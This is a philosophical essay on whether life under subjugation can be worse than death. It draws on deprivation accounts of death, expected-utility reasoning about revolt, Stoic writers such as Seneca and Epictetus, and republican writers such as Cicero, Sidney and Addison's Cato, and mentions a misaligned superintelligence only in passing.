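# Whether life under subjugation can be worse than death

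## What it means for a life to be worse than death

Whether life under subjugation can be worse than death is a question about well-being that people have long raised in political arguments. Stoic philosophers, republican writers and campaigners against slavery said that death is better than slavery. Others, including the first-century historian Josephus and the twentieth-century philosopher Bertrand Russell, said that life under a master is still worth keeping. The question also bears on a possible future in which people live at the mercy of a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans whose goals differ from those its makers intended.

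Subjugation is living under a power that can interfere in one's choices at will and that one cannot check. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit call such power domination, and hold that it exists even if its holder never interferes. Historical slavery was subjugation, but masters also beat people, forced them to work, and sold their husbands, wives and children away from them. Any of this could make a life terrible, so someone who called death better than slavery may have had in mind the beatings or the sale of family members rather than the mere fact of having a master.

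Judging how bad subjugation is in itself requires a case of it without pain, want or fear. One such case is a woman whose master could overrule any choice she makes about her work, her marriage or where she lives, and would answer to nobody for it, but who leaves her alone. She eats well, has friends, reads what she likes and does not lie awake wondering whether he will change his mind. Her lack of fear is unrealistic, since anyone in her position would have reason to worry, but the case has to exclude fear because it might be what makes her life bad. Without it, only her lack of freedom is left to make her life worse than death. If that is not enough, then when slavery was worse than death, it was at least partly because of what masters did with their power and the dread of what they might do.

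In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a similar case, in which a brain injury reduces an intelligent adult to the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian to satisfy his few remaining desires. The man does not mind, yet Nagel counts the injury as a severe misfortune for him. The woman in the test case has kept her mind, so her loss is smaller. Nagel also compares the injured man with the adult he could have been, not with a dead man. A life can fall far short of the one a person might have had and still be much better for them than death.

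### Comparing a life with death

It is not obvious how to compare a life with death, since a dead person has no condition to examine. Most philosophers who attempt it use the deprivation account, on which death is bad for a person because of the life it takes away. Nagel argues that being dead has no bad features of its own. People who dread death do not usually dread unconsciousness that takes nothing from their waking life, and he thinks almost anyone would be indifferent between dying today and entering a coma today that ends in death twenty years later. They care about losing conscious life. Nagel counts perception, desire, activity and thought among its goods, but allows that enough particular evils could perhaps outweigh them.

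Fred Feldman, who gives the same explanation of death's badness in Feldman (2011), in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, also supplied a formula for it. As Bergström (2014) reports it, the value of a possible world *w* for a person *s*, written V(*s*, *w*), is everything good for *s* in that world minus everything bad for *s* in it. To find out what death costs someone, one subtracts:

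V(*s*, world where *s* lives on) − V(*s*, world where *s* dies now)

A person's remaining life is worse than death for them if its bads outweigh its goods. If its goods outweigh its bads, death is bad for them. The neutral level is the point where the goods and bads balance, so that living on is neither better nor worse for the person than dying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates this with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Suppose she would otherwise have prospered for twenty-five years and then suffered for five. Her death is bad for her, because the good years outweigh the bad ones. Now suppose she would instead have fared badly for twenty-five years and tolerably for the last five. Her death may then be good for her overall, even though it deprives her of five years worth having. The second case resembles a long and cruel subjugation that ends while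 the person is still alive. Whether such a life is worth living through depends on how bad the early years are and how good the later ones are. If each bad year counts for −2 and each later year for +6, the total is −20. If each later year counts for +12, the total is +10, and living on is better.

A subjugated person who dies loses her subjugated life and whatever chance of release was in it. She does not lose a free life, because her master has already taken that. Death may well be a smaller loss for her than for a free person, but it is still a loss if the rest of her life, including the chance of release, would have had a value above zero.

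Death counts as zero because it adds nothing to the life that came before it, not because the dead have a welfare level of zero. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a corpse has no level of welfare at all, any more than a bag of concrete has. The zero is also different from the point at which a life is worth starting. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, distinguishes between whether it is better for a living person to go on than to die now and whether it is better that a life occurs than that it never does. A couple in bondage might decide against having a child there without thinking that a child already born would be better off dead.

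Whether a life is worse than death also depends on how its years add up. The simplest rule, which Broome calls the total theory in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, is that a life is as good as the sum of its times: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ. An extra year then improves a life whenever that year is above zero. On the rival average theory, a life is as good as the average of its years. Suppose someone has had thirty free years at 100 each and faces thirty subjugated years at 20. Living on lowers the average from 100 to 60, so on this theory it is worse than dying. For someone born into subjugation, with every year at 20, living on changes nothing. Subjugation would be worse than death only for people who had once been free. Some may find that attractive, but the theory also implies that a free person at 100 is better off dead than living one more year at 99, which is very hard to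 believe. The view that a life is only as good as its final moment has the same problem. Broome does not choose among these theories, but the total theory is the safer starting point for the question of subjugation.

### The Epicurean objection

The Greek philosopher Epicurus denied that death is good or bad for anyone. In *Letter to Menoeceus*, he wrote that "death is nothing to us", because while a person exists death has not arrived, and once it has arrived the person is gone. In full, the argument is that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and anything else is good or bad for a person only by giving them good or bad experiences. Dying may hurt, but being dead is not an experience and gives them none. If the argument works, nobody could be better or worse off dead than enslaved, so it counts equally against the Stoic and the person who clings to life. In the same letter, however,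 Epicurus observed that people sometimes choose death "as a respite from the evils in life".

The usual reply to Epicurus rejects the premise that things can be good or bad for people only by giving them experiences. An anaesthetic before surgery is good for a patient because it prevents pain, whether or not it gives her any pleasure. Things can benefit or harm people by what they prevent, and death prevents a great deal. Broome adds that Epicurus could be wrong about death even if he was right that only sensations matter. If an editor cuts the last chapter of a book, the book loses six thousand words, although none of the remaining pages loses any. Similarly, death can make a whole life worse than it would have been, even though there is no moment at which the dead person suffers the harm. Death can also make a life better, just as a book can be better without a bad last chapter even though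 the remaining pages are unchanged.

Someone unconvinced by this can still take part in the argument. In *Death and the Value of Life*, McMahan (1988) thought Epicurus's reasoning valid but drew the odd-sounding conclusion that continuing to live can be good even if death is not bad. An Epicurean can therefore ask whether a subjugated person's remaining years are worth having, which is the only question the comparison requires.

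### What "liberty or death" can mean

A person who says "liberty or death" may mean that freedom is worth risking death for, that some amount of freedom is worth more than any length of unfree life, or that unfree life is worse than death for the person living it. These claims are easy to confuse, but only the third puts unfree life below the neutral level.

It can be rational to risk death to escape subjugation even when subjugation is better than death. Suppose the rest of someone's life is worth 100 to them in freedom and 20 in subjugation, and death is worth 0. If a revolt is equally likely to bring freedom or death, its expected value is ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50. Submission is worth 20, so revolt is the rational choice by a wide margin. More generally, if the chance of success is *p*, revolt is worth 100*p*, which is more than 20 whenever *p* is above 20%.

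This way of weighing uncertain outcomes is expected utility theory, which Broome recommends for life-and-death decisions generally, such as whether to accept aggressive treatment for a terminal illness. It depends on death being a finite loss. Broome argues that it is, because a person who dies loses only the rest of a life that was going to end anyway. If the loss were infinite, no chance of freedom would justify any risk of death, and even slightly unhealthy foods, such as doughnuts, would not be worth eating.

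The 20% threshold changes under more realistic assumptions. Failed rebels do not always die, and if failure means a harsher subjugation worth −20, the revolt needs a chance of success above one in three. If there is a one-in-four chance that the master will soon free this person anyway, waiting is worth 40, and a revolt that risks death needs a better than 40% chance of success. These exact figures are not very reliable. Broome expects that there is sometimes no determinate answer to whether prolonging a life while lowering its quality is good or bad. If we can say only that subjugation is worth between 10 and 40, a revolt with even odds is still clearly rational, but it is unclear whether one with a 25% chance is.

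The willingness of people in the past to risk death is therefore weak evidence about whether they thought their lives worth living. Someone who revolts on a one-in-twenty chance of freedom may be rating subjugation at just under 5 on this scale, which is low but still better than death. Only someone who would choose death with no chance of freedom has rated subjugation as worse than death, and only if they are considering nothing but their own good.

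The claim that some amount of freedom is worth more than any length of unfree life raises the separate question of whether enough of a small good can outweigh a large one. Roger Crisp, in a passage reproduced in BLTC Research's *Haydn and the Oyster*, imagines an angel offering a soul either the composer Joseph Haydn's seventy-seven years or the life of an oyster, which is mildly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. Derek Parfit compared a hundred years of extremely high quality with an eternity of muzak and potatoes. He said the hundred years would be the better life, though every day of the eternity would be worth living. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call this relation weak superiority, meaning that enough of one good is better than any amount of another, even though more of the other is always an improvement. They note that someone could hold that no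 amount of trivial pleasure makes up for the loss of autonomy.

A period of freedom can be better than any length of subjugation even if subjugation is never worse than death, as an example adapted from Arrhenius and Rabinowicz shows. Suppose death is worth 0, a free decade is worth 5, the first subjugated decade is worth 2, and each later one is worth half as much as the one before. The subjugated decades never add up to 4, so the free decade is better than any number of them. But each one still adds something, so the person would never be better off dead. A desperate revolt would not be justified on these values either, because a gamble between death and one free decade needs a nearly 80% chance of success to be better than a very long subjugated life worth nearly 4. For any chance of freedom to be worth taking, freedom would have to be infinitely better or belong to a higher order of value,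 and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that superiority requires neither.

The halving is hard to justify if the woman's tenth decade is as pleasant as her first. But without some such decline, it is hard to hold that enough freedom outranks any length of subjugation without holding that a little freedom does too. Suppose that twenty subjugated years are at least as good as one free year. Take fifty free years and replace them, one at a time, with twenty subjugated years each. If no replacement makes the whole worse, the resulting thousand subjugated years are at least as good as the fifty free ones, and the same reasoning works for any number of free years. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato, 2026) proves the general point. If any two lives are comparable and swaps of this kind never make things worse, then whenever enough freedom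 outranks every length of subjugation, a single unit of freedom does too. That unit could be an afternoon, and it is hard to believe that one free afternoon outranks any length of subjugation.

Freedom also comes in degrees, which raises a further difficulty. One could shrink the master's power a little at a time, one kind of decision after another, until the person is free. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that if the top of such a series is weakly superior to the bottom, then some step in it is weakly superior to the step just below. So one small extra freedom makes enough of the slightly freer life better than any length of the slightly less free one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz consider two responses. A defender can accept this result and say that superiority need not mean being much better, or can give superiority up.

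This arithmetic cannot establish that unfree life is worse for the person than death. That depends on whether the number given to life under subjugation is above or below zero, and the examples assumed a negative number where the master was cruel or harsh and a positive one otherwise. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit describes painless but drab lives, with nothing bad and little good in them, and places them just above the level at which life stops being worth living. If lacking freedom is only a privation, the absence of something good, it can pull the woman in the test case down towards such a life but not below zero. To take her below zero, it would have to be a robust bad, something that counts against a life in its own right, and it would have to outweigh her friends, her books and everything else she still enjoys.

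## The Stoic view of slavery and death

In the first century AD, the Roman statesman Seneca wrote in *Moral Letters to Lucilius* that "the foulest death is preferable to the cleanest slavery". Seneca was a Stoic, a follower of the school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC. His claim is odd because the Stoics held that neither being enslaved nor dying is an evil. So a Stoic who prefers death to slavery cannot simply mean that slavery is the worse of two evils.

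### What the Stoics counted as good and bad

According to Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), an ancient collection of philosophers' lives, the Stoics thought that only virtues such as justice and courage are good and only the opposite vices are bad. Everything else, including life and death, health and disease, pleasure and pain, and wealth and poverty, is "indifferent", meaning that it neither benefits nor harms anyone. The Stoics argued that a good thing must benefit people just as a hot thing must warm them, whereas health and wealth can be used well or badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Stoicism, they therefore held that a virtuous person under torture is exactly as happy as before it began.

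The Stoics thought some things other than virtue were still worth choosing. These "preferred" indifferents accord with human nature, and a reasonable person will normally choose health over illness and life over death. Diogenes Laertius does not name freedom or slavery in his lists of indifferents, but legal slavery seems to belong with poverty and low birth among the things a Stoic would rather avoid. A scholar quoted in foldl.me's *Marcus Aurelius and slavery in the Roman Empire* classes legal slavery as an external condition that is "neither good nor bad".

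The Stoics also used the word "slavery" for something they did think bad. Diogenes Laertius reports that they called the wise free and everyone else a slave, because they defined freedom as the power of independent action, which they thought bad people lack. Whether someone was a slave in this sense did not depend on whether he had an owner. The Stoics called lordship over slaves an evil too, which fits their theory if the evil is the master's injustice. On that theory, the person he owns loses only something she would prefer to have.

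### Why a Stoic might still choose death

Cicero's *De Finibus* sets out the Stoic rule for deciding whether to go on living. The speaker is Cato the Younger, a Roman senator whose own suicide became the best-known Stoic example. Under the rule, a person should stay alive if their life contains, or will probably contain, mostly things that accord with nature, and should leave it if it contains mostly things contrary to nature. Because virtue and vice do not decide the question, a wise man can have reason to die although he is happy, and a fool can have reason to live although he is miserable.

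Under Cicero's rule, an enslaved person could have reason to die. A man who is ill, beaten and worked to exhaustion in a mine has few natural advantages left, but his pain and illness would count just as heavily if he were free. The woman in the test case, whose master never interferes with her, has her health, her friends and enough to eat. These advantages outweigh the disadvantage of her legal status, so by the same rule she should live.

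Ancient critics thought the rule absurd because it let a wise man, who already has everything he needs for happiness, give up that happiness for lack of health, which the Stoics said adds nothing to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia puts the general objection as a dilemma. If health is worth pursuing because it makes people happier, it is a good, which the Stoics denied. If it is worth pursuing for some other reason, then happiness is not the ultimate goal that the Stoics said it was. One reply is that people who cannot see the future do best to choose what is natural, because this is usually the most reliable way to follow the plan of Zeus, the rational principle that governs the world. Their happiness depends on choosing well, whether or not they get what they choose. This reply may make the theory consistent, but it implies that a Stoic who chooses death is not escaping anything bad.

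The Stoics also listed acceptable reasons for ending one's life. Diogenes Laertius mentions dying for one's country or friends, intolerable pain, mutilation and incurable disease, but not slavery. According to *The Stoics' Five Reasons for Suicide*, Chrysippus or perhaps a successor compared life to a party that can break up early, for example because the food has run out or rowdy strangers have burst in. The strangers correspond to tyrants "forcing us to do shameful deeds or say forbidden things". The other reasons are an urgent call to save one's city, long illness, poverty and dementia. Living under a tyrant is not on this list unless the tyrant demands something shameful.

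Stephens (2014), in *Epictetus on Fearing Death*, cites the classicist Walter Englert's explanation of how the Stoics could count pain, poverty and illness as reasons to die without considering them evils. In Englert's view, the Stoics thought these conditions mattered when they stopped a person from practising virtue, and that anyone who could still act virtuously should stay alive. On this interpretation, whether a life in slavery is worth continuing depends on how far it allows decent action, and enslaved people can be honest, brave and kind to one another.

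### Seneca's captives

In his seventieth letter, Seneca described a man from Rhodes whom a tyrant kept in a cage and fed like an animal. When someone advised the prisoner to end his life, he replied that a man may hope for anything while he is alive. Seneca called this reply unmanly. He allowed that it might be true, but answered that "life is not to be purchased at any price".

The Rhodian's reply is reasonable if what matters is his own good. If his time in the cage is worth −10 to him and his life after release would be worth 100, waiting is better than dying as long as his chance of release is above 10%. Seneca objected to staying alive through "a shameful confession of weakness", which is a complaint about the man's character rather than his chances. But in the story the Rhodian only eats and hopes, without betraying or flattering anyone, and hope is not obviously a vice.

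In the same letter, Seneca approved of Socrates for spending thirty days in prison awaiting execution. Socrates stayed alive to obey the laws and set his friends an example, not in the hope of being spared. So Seneca accepted living on as a prisoner if the reason was good enough. He also wrote that no general rule can settle whether someone facing death at another's hands should wait for it. This is much more cautious than his remark about the cleanest slavery.

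That remark ends a story about a German captive who killed himself before a morning show while the Romans were training him to fight wild animals. In another of Seneca's stories, a captive forced to take part in a staged sea battle killed himself after asking why he had not already escaped "all this torture and all this mockery". Seneca drew the lesson that dying is more honourable than killing. These men faced violence, humiliation and probably an early death in the arena, and the man in the sea battle was also expected to kill. Their slavery was among the worst kinds, so their choices are poor evidence about clean slavery.

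The Spartan boy in Seneca's seventy-seventh letter, *On Taking One's Own Life*, is a better case for Seneca's view. The boy, a prisoner of war, kept shouting that he would not be a slave, and killed himself when his captors gave him his first menial job, fetching a chamber pot. Seneca mentioned no beating or hunger. He asked his reader whether he would not rather have his own son die this way than reach old age "by weakly yielding". But the boy had only just been captured, and the story does not show what his life would have been like or whether he would have come to value it.

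Seneca then called the reader a slave to other people, to business and to life itself, arguing that life without the courage to die is slavery. His examples had moved from a boy who belonged to an enemy to a rich man afraid of losing his dinners. If fearing death makes someone a slave, the boy was free as soon as he stopped fearing it, and he could have carried the chamber pot as a free person. Seneca's definition therefore removes the boy's reason for dying, because he already had the freedom he wanted.

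### An exit that is always open

Seneca's argument depends on a subjugated person's power to end their own life. He wrote that nobody can complain of life because "it keeps no one against his will". If that is true, anyone who remains under a master has in a sense agreed to remain. The power to die also limits the master's control, because someone prepared to die can refuse orders despite threats of pain or death. Seneca thought that fortune has no power over such a person.

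Both steps fail if a master can prevent suicide. A prisoner who wanted to die and could not would be living against his will, through no fault of his own. Seneca insisted that anyone with enough courage would find a way, but his evidence came from people who had succeeded, and he would not have heard admiring stories about captives whose guards stopped them. Suicide could be difficult even for free people. In Seneca's seventy-seventh letter, a wealthy invalid who has decided to die needs help from his slaves, who refuse until a Stoic friend reassures them that they will not be punished.

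The assumption would also make torture, famine and disease voluntary, since people can escape those by dying too. Seneca did conclude that nobody is unhappy except by his own fault. But people stay alive for the sake of their children, or because they hope for release, or because they find death terrible. Staying alive for these reasons is not consent to what a master does to them, just as handing over a purse to save one's life is not agreeing to be robbed.

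Epictetus, a later Stoic, relied on the same assumption. He compared life to a smoky house whose door is always open, so anyone inside can stay if the smoke is bearable and leave if it is not. Stephens points out that Epictetus did not seem to consider injuries that suddenly leave a person unable to act. He suspects that Epictetus would have told such a person to ask for help, but an illness or injury can also take away speech. A master with complete control over someone's body could deliberately put them in the same position.

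### Epictetus and the chamber pot

Early in his life, Epictetus was a slave of Epaphroditus, a secretary to Nero whom Funk describes as an abusive master. Like Seneca, he discussed carrying a chamber pot, but he did not think that everyone should refuse to do it. In *The Discourses*, which his student Arrian wrote down, he says that one man may reasonably hold the pot for someone else because he will otherwise be beaten and given no food, while another man finds the task intolerable. Epictetus tells a questioner to hold the pot if he is comparing only food and beatings. Whether the task is beneath him is for the questioner to judge, since he alone knows "at what price" he sells himself.

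Epictetus used the Greek word *prosōpon* for what is at stake in such choices. Stephens translates it as the kind of person one is, which includes a person's roles, commitments and chosen way of life. Epictetus admired an Olympic athlete who refused an amputation that might have saved his life, and said that he himself would sooner lose his head than shave off his philosopher's beard. But he did not expect every athlete or every bearded man to do the same. On this view, the Spartan boy may have acted reasonably, and another boy could have acted just as reasonably by doing the job and growing old.

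The Stoic view also does not treat every death the same way. Stephens notes that the athlete did not seek death but turned down one means of avoiding it. Similarly, when the emperor Vespasian told the senator Helvidius Priscus to stay silent in the senate or die, Helvidius answered that it was the emperor's part to kill and his own to die without fear. He was willing to live under Vespasian but not to stay silent on his orders.

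Epictetus was sometimes hard on people who preferred death to a loss of liberty. The senator Thrasea used to say that he would rather be killed today than banished tomorrow. Epictetus repeated the reply of his own teacher, Musonius Rufus, that if Thrasea thought death the heavier misfortune, it was foolish to choose it, and if he thought it the lighter one, nobody had given him the choice. Epictetus preferred the example of Agrippinus, who, on learning that he had been banished but could keep his property, suggested going to his estate at Aricia for dinner. Epictetus also dissuaded a friend who had resolved to die for no good reason. On Stephens's account, he thought death reasonable only in extreme circumstances with no prospect of improvement, so he would have seen the Rhodian's hope as some reason to stay alive.

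In a longer discourse on freedom, Epictetus defined a free person as one who lives as he wishes and whom nobody can compel or hinder. Owning things does not make a master free in this sense, because someone else can always take them away. But nobody can force a person to believe what seems false to her or to want what she does not want. A master can chain her leg without controlling her will. Epictetus's example was the philosopher Diogenes, who was captured and sold by pirates. Diogenes scolded the pirates for feeding their prisoners badly and told his buyer how to raise his children. By the same definition, a man who has twice been consul is a slave if he lives in fear of the emperor. Literary Hub's *What the Stoic Philosophers Knew About Being Free* explains the contrast by saying that enslaved people had minds as well as bodies, and that minds can have masters of their own.

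Epictetus also discussed something close to subjugation without suffering. He said that the more comfortably a tame lion lives, the more slavish it is, and he praised captive birds that die rather than put up with a cage. This sounds like Seneca, but it is hard to square with Diogenes, who put up with captivity and was free. Unlike a lion, a woman can decide how to regard her master. Epictetus should therefore call her free if she could lose her master's favour without being shaken, and a slave if she would do anything to keep it. She does not need to die to become free in either case.

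This consolation is somewhat evasive. As *A Healthy Modern Stoicism* points out, the Stoics never challenged slavery as an institution, and their praise of inner freedom raises the question of whether they condoned it. Epictetus thought that a master who puts someone in chains is harmed by his own injustice, but that the person in chains need not be harmed at all. This makes it hard to explain why the injustice is so serious.

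### Cato and his son

Cato's suicide in 46 BC is a good test of these ideas because he would otherwise have lived at Julius Caesar's mercy, but probably in comfort. Caesar had won the civil war, and Cato was in the North African city of Utica with the remains of the losing side. He had little reason to expect chains or beatings. Plutarch, in *Cato the Younger*, thought that Caesar would probably have treated him mildly, though he admitted that nobody could know. When Caesar heard of the death, he said that he begrudged it to Cato, because Cato had begrudged him the chance to spare his life.

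A Stoic could not say that Caesar's victory had enslaved Cato in the sense that mattered, and Seneca avoided saying so. In the speech he wrote for Cato, which appears in Stoic Breviary's *Seneca, Moral Letters 24.3* (2022), Cato says that he fought for his country's freedom rather than his own, and wanted "only to live among the free". His own freedom was safe, but he had lost the republic in which he had spent his life and thought its cause was beyond hope.

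The Christian philosopher Augustine was unconvinced. In *The City of God*, he asked why Cato, if he thought it a disgrace to live under Caesar's rule, had encouraged his son to trust in Caesar's generosity instead of persuading him to die with him. Augustine concluded that Cato cannot have thought such a life shameful, and that he killed himself because he could not bear to give Caesar the glory of pardoning him. Augustine preferred Job, who endured terrible suffering, and the saints who bore captivity and oppression without killing themselves.

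This is a strong objection to the general claim that life under a master is worse than death. Cato loved his son, and a loving father would not recommend a life he thought worse for his son than death. He might have thought Caesar's rule bad for everyone but still bearable. Augustine's explanation of Cato's motive is more speculative, since Cato's reasons for refusing a pardon may not have applied to his son.

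Cicero, who urged death before slavery in his speeches against Mark Antony, held in *On Duties* that Cato's suicide suited his character but would not have suited everyone's. Stephens reports that this view rests on a theory that people have several roles at once, including their shared human nature, individual temperament, social position and chosen career. An act can therefore fit one person's roles and not another's. Cato had led the resistance to Caesar, and his son had no such record to live up to. The other Romans at Utica seem to have seen the difference too. In Plutarch's account, when they decided to beg Caesar for mercy, they told Cato that they were not Catos and asked him to pity their weakness.

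Cicero clears Cato of inconsistency, but only by giving up the general claim. His reply implies that living under Caesar was acceptable for most people, including most of those who had fought him. Cicero also needs a way to tell which characters are worth dying to preserve. A stubborn man may find it in character to refuse every favour, and the historian John Rist thought such pride explained the Stoic attitude. Stephens disagrees, and says that what counts is being true to a considered idea of who one is. But being in character cannot be enough. The friend whom Epictetus talked out of dying was very stubborn about it, and Epictetus thought him wrong because he had no good reason to die.

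Cato wanted to be judged on his reasons. Plutarch writes that Cato's son and friends came to him in tears after someone had taken away his sword. Cato asked when anyone had found him insane, and complained that people were stopping him from using his own judgement instead of trying to show him where his decision was mistaken. He was in effect demanding control over his own death, which the people who loved him had briefly taken away.

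### What a master could make someone do or become

The Stoics' theory of value cannot support the claim that slavery itself makes a life worse than death. They counted only vice as bad, and being owned is not a vice. They could appeal to natural disadvantages, as Cicero's rule does, but a comfortable slave has few of these. The remaining reasons a Stoic could give are the shameful things a master might make a slave do, or the kind of person the slave might become under him.

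Suppose a master orders a woman to give false evidence against a friend and threatens to kill her if she refuses. The Stoics thought betraying a friend is bad and dying is not, so she should refuse even if he kills her. But she does not have to kill herself to refuse. She can say no, as Helvidius did, and leave her master to decide whether to carry out his threat. If he backs down, she is alive and has done nothing wrong. Killing herself first would help her avoid the betrayal only if she expected to give in.

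Many people would give in, especially if the master threatened their children. For them, death could prevent a serious wrong. But the Stoics probably could not say that death was better for these people than living on. In *De Finibus* Cicero's Stoic denies that vice alone is a reason to die, because a bad person is equally miserable whether he leaves life or stays, and more years of misery give him no further reason to leave. The total theory, by contrast, adds up a person's years, so each bad year makes a life worse. The Stoics could say that someone ought to die rather than commit a particular wrong, but that is a claim about how to act, and it does not imply that the rest of her life would have negative value.

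A master might also damage the mind that makes virtue possible. According to Diogenes Laertius, the early Stoics disagreed about whether a wise person could lose virtue. Cleanthes, the second head of the school, thought that virtue can never be lost, which would mean that no master could take away the only thing a Stoic considers good. His successor, Chrysippus, thought that drunkenness or melancholy could destroy it. If so, a master could destroy a person's virtue by drugging her or driving her mad, and she might have a Stoic reason to prefer dying first. Her reason would be the loss of her mind, so a free person who expected to lose her mind through illness would have the same reason.

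None of this applies to the woman in the test case. Her master gives her no shameful orders and does not interfere with her thinking. Comfort might make her servile, and she might begin to praise opinions she thinks foolish to keep her books and friends. The Stoics would call that a vice and a real form of slavery. They would also say she could end it by changing what she values, which she can do only if she stays alive.

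## The republican view of life at another's mercy

Republicans, unlike the Stoics, could say that having a master is bad in itself, and they built their politics on that claim. In the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, people are free only if nobody has unchecked power over them, and the opposite of a free person is a slave. Republicans often added that death is better than slavery. Some of the strongest versions of that claim come from the *Philippics*, the speeches that Cicero wrote against Mark Antony in 44 and 43 BC. Julius Caesar was dead, and Cicero believed that Antony meant to replace him as sole ruler of Rome.

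### Cicero against Antony

Cicero wrote in *Philippics* 2.113 that slavery is "the worst of all evils" and that people should repel it by war and, if need be, even by death. Taken literally, this makes slavery worse than death, if death is an evil at all. But Cicero was explaining why Rome should not accept peace on Antony's terms, and he had in mind the deaths of people resisting.

Cicero told Calenus, a senator who favoured peace, that even if a master is not tyrannical, it is "a most miserable thing" that he could be if he chose (*Philippics* 8.12). The woman in the test case is in a similar situation, since her master leaves her alone. Cicero seems to have thought this miserable both because of the master's power itself and because a master's favour may not last. He warned Calenus, who hoped to do well under Antony, that royal power is neither stable nor pleasant. The second reason does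 not apply in the test case. Cicero also concluded only that slavery is a just and necessary cause for war.

Cicero goes further in the tenth speech of his *Philippicae*, where he says that life is more than breathing and that "there is literally no life at all for one who is a slave". He adds that if avoiding the present danger could make Romans immortal, they would have even more reason to avoid slavery, because it would last longer.

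These two remarks are inconsistent. If a slave has no life at all, her years are worth nothing, like the coma in Nagel's example, even if they never end. A long slavery can be worse than a short one only if each year is worth less than zero. At −1 a year, thirty years total −30 and a thousand years total −1,000.

Cicero seems to put slavery below the neutral level, not just below freedom. On a milder reading, a longer slavery is worse only because it takes away more years of freedom, which could be true even if the enslaved years were pleasant. But in Cicero's example only those who submit become immortal, while those who fight can hope for a few decades of freedom at most. If every enslaved year had the same positive value, however small, an endless supply of them would eventually be worth more than those decades. Cicero's reasons, however, have little to do with how a slave's life goes.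 He says that Romans measure everything by dignity and virtue, and that it is unworthy of a man to hesitate over giving his country a life he must lose anyway.

Cicero also says, "All nations can endure slavery. Our state can not," and explains that other peoples will put up with anything to avoid toil and pain. This is contemptuous, and it damages his own case. If everyone else can bear slavery, then a Roman finds it unbearable because of his upbringing. A republican could reply that other nations misjudged their own good, or had lived under masters for so long that they no longer noticed the harm. That is possible, but it needs an argument about what the harm is, which Cicero doesn't give.

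Romans were less united than Cicero claimed when he said that they had always preferred death to slavery. Dickinson College Commentaries calls this picture largely wishful thinking, since most Romans showed little enthusiasm for the republican cause after Caesar's assassination. The commentary explains that liberty mainly meant having no tyrant and a fair chance at high office for the ruling elite, and voting and protection from abusive magistrates for ordinary citizens. Losing these things is serious, but a senator whom Antony spared would still have had his estates and his slaves. Cicero did not extend his concern to the slaves. In *On Duties*, written in the same period, he called it madness to rule free citizens by fear, but accepted that masters must be severe with slaves they cannot otherwise control.

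### Sidney's definition

The English politician Algernon Sidney turned Cicero's point about the harmless master into a definition. Sidney conspired to rebel against Charles II and was executed in 1683. His main book, published after his death, was very influential in the American colonies, according to Steelman (2008) in *Sidney, Algernon (1623-1683)*. West (1996) notes in *Sidney, Filmer & Locke on Monarchical Power* that Thomas Jefferson ranked him with John Locke as a source of American ideas about liberty.

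Sidney argues in his *Discourses* that liberty consists solely in "an independency upon the Will of another". He defines a slave as someone who controls neither his person nor his goods and "enjoys all at the will of his Master". Sidney was answering Robert Filmer, who held that people are most free under a monarch with unlimited power. Sidney joked that, if Filmer were right, the framers of Magna Carta should have added a clause keeping it in force only as long as the king pleased.

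This definition does not rank slavery against death. Sidney defends revolt against a ruler who breaks the law. He says that in the worst cases either the tyrant responsible or the nation must perish, and he recommends the tyrant's death.

Sidney's definition of slavery also covers so many people that it would be hard to reconcile with the claim that slavery is worse than death. He treated the subjects of the kings of France as slaves, along with the Turks and the ancient Egyptians. By this definition, a prosperous wine merchant in Bordeaux was a slave to the king, and his wife was a slave to both the king and her husband. It is hard to believe that they would have been better off dead, and Sidney does not suggest it.

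### An hour of virtuous liberty

Joseph Addison's play about the republican Cato was a success from its first performance in London on 14 April 1713. It had supporters across the political spectrum and became popular in North America too (Henderson and Yellin 2004, *Addison's Cato*). Its most quotable lines are "A day, an hour, of virtuous liberty, / Is worth a whole eternity in bondage." An anthology had printed them on their own by 1724 (Digital Miscellanies Index, *A day an hour of virtuous liberty*). In the play the lines give a reason to wait, though out of context they sound like a reason to die.

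Cato and what remains of the senate are in Utica, with Caesar approaching. Sempronius wants to charge at Caesar's army immediately, and Lucius wants peace. Cato rejects both. He says the city still has its walls and allies, and "'Twill never be too late / To sue for chains". By holding out, they can at least gain Rome another day of liberty.

This plan can be justified by a much weaker claim than the couplet's claim about eternity. If the senators hold out for a day and then surrender, they exchange one day of bondage for one day of freedom, and everything after that is the same as if they had surrendered at once. The delay is worthwhile as long as a free day is better than an unfree one, Caesar does not harden his terms, and nobody dies in the meantime.

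Taken by itself, the couplet supports the claim that some amount of freedom is worth more than any length of unfree life, but not the claim that unfree life is worse than death. The comparison is high praise for liberty only if bondage has some value. If every year of bondage were worth less than nothing, even an hour of dreamless sleep would be worth more than an eternity of it. By choosing an hour, Cato also openly accepts that even a tiny amount of freedom is worth more than any amount of pleasant subjugation, which is the implication that made this kind of superiority hard to believe.

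The word "virtuous" complicates matters further. Cato goes on to ask the senators to fill their remaining time with resolution, friendship, bravery and every other virtue they can. An hour like that may be worth a great deal, but it contains goods other than liberty, and the friendships, at least, could survive Caesar's arrival.

In Addison's *Cato*, the lines that come closest to calling slavery worse than death belong to Sempronius, who asks how Romans can debate whether to choose "slav'ry or death" and declares that without liberty "Life grows insipid". Sempronius is a traitor who has already arranged to join Caesar, plans to hide it by ranting about Rome, and wants Cato's daughter as his captive when the city falls. Addison evidently knew that such talk could be insincere. An insipid life is also not worse than death, since it resembles the drab lives that Parfit considered barely worth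 living.

Cato himself is sincere. When Caesar's envoy offers to spare him, he answers that he "Disdains a life which [Caesar] has power to offer". Later, when Lucius points out that Caesar is humane and would treat him generously, Cato replies, "Curse on his virtues! they've undone his country". This is a very republican reply, because Caesar's kindness does not limit his power and makes people more willing to accept that power.

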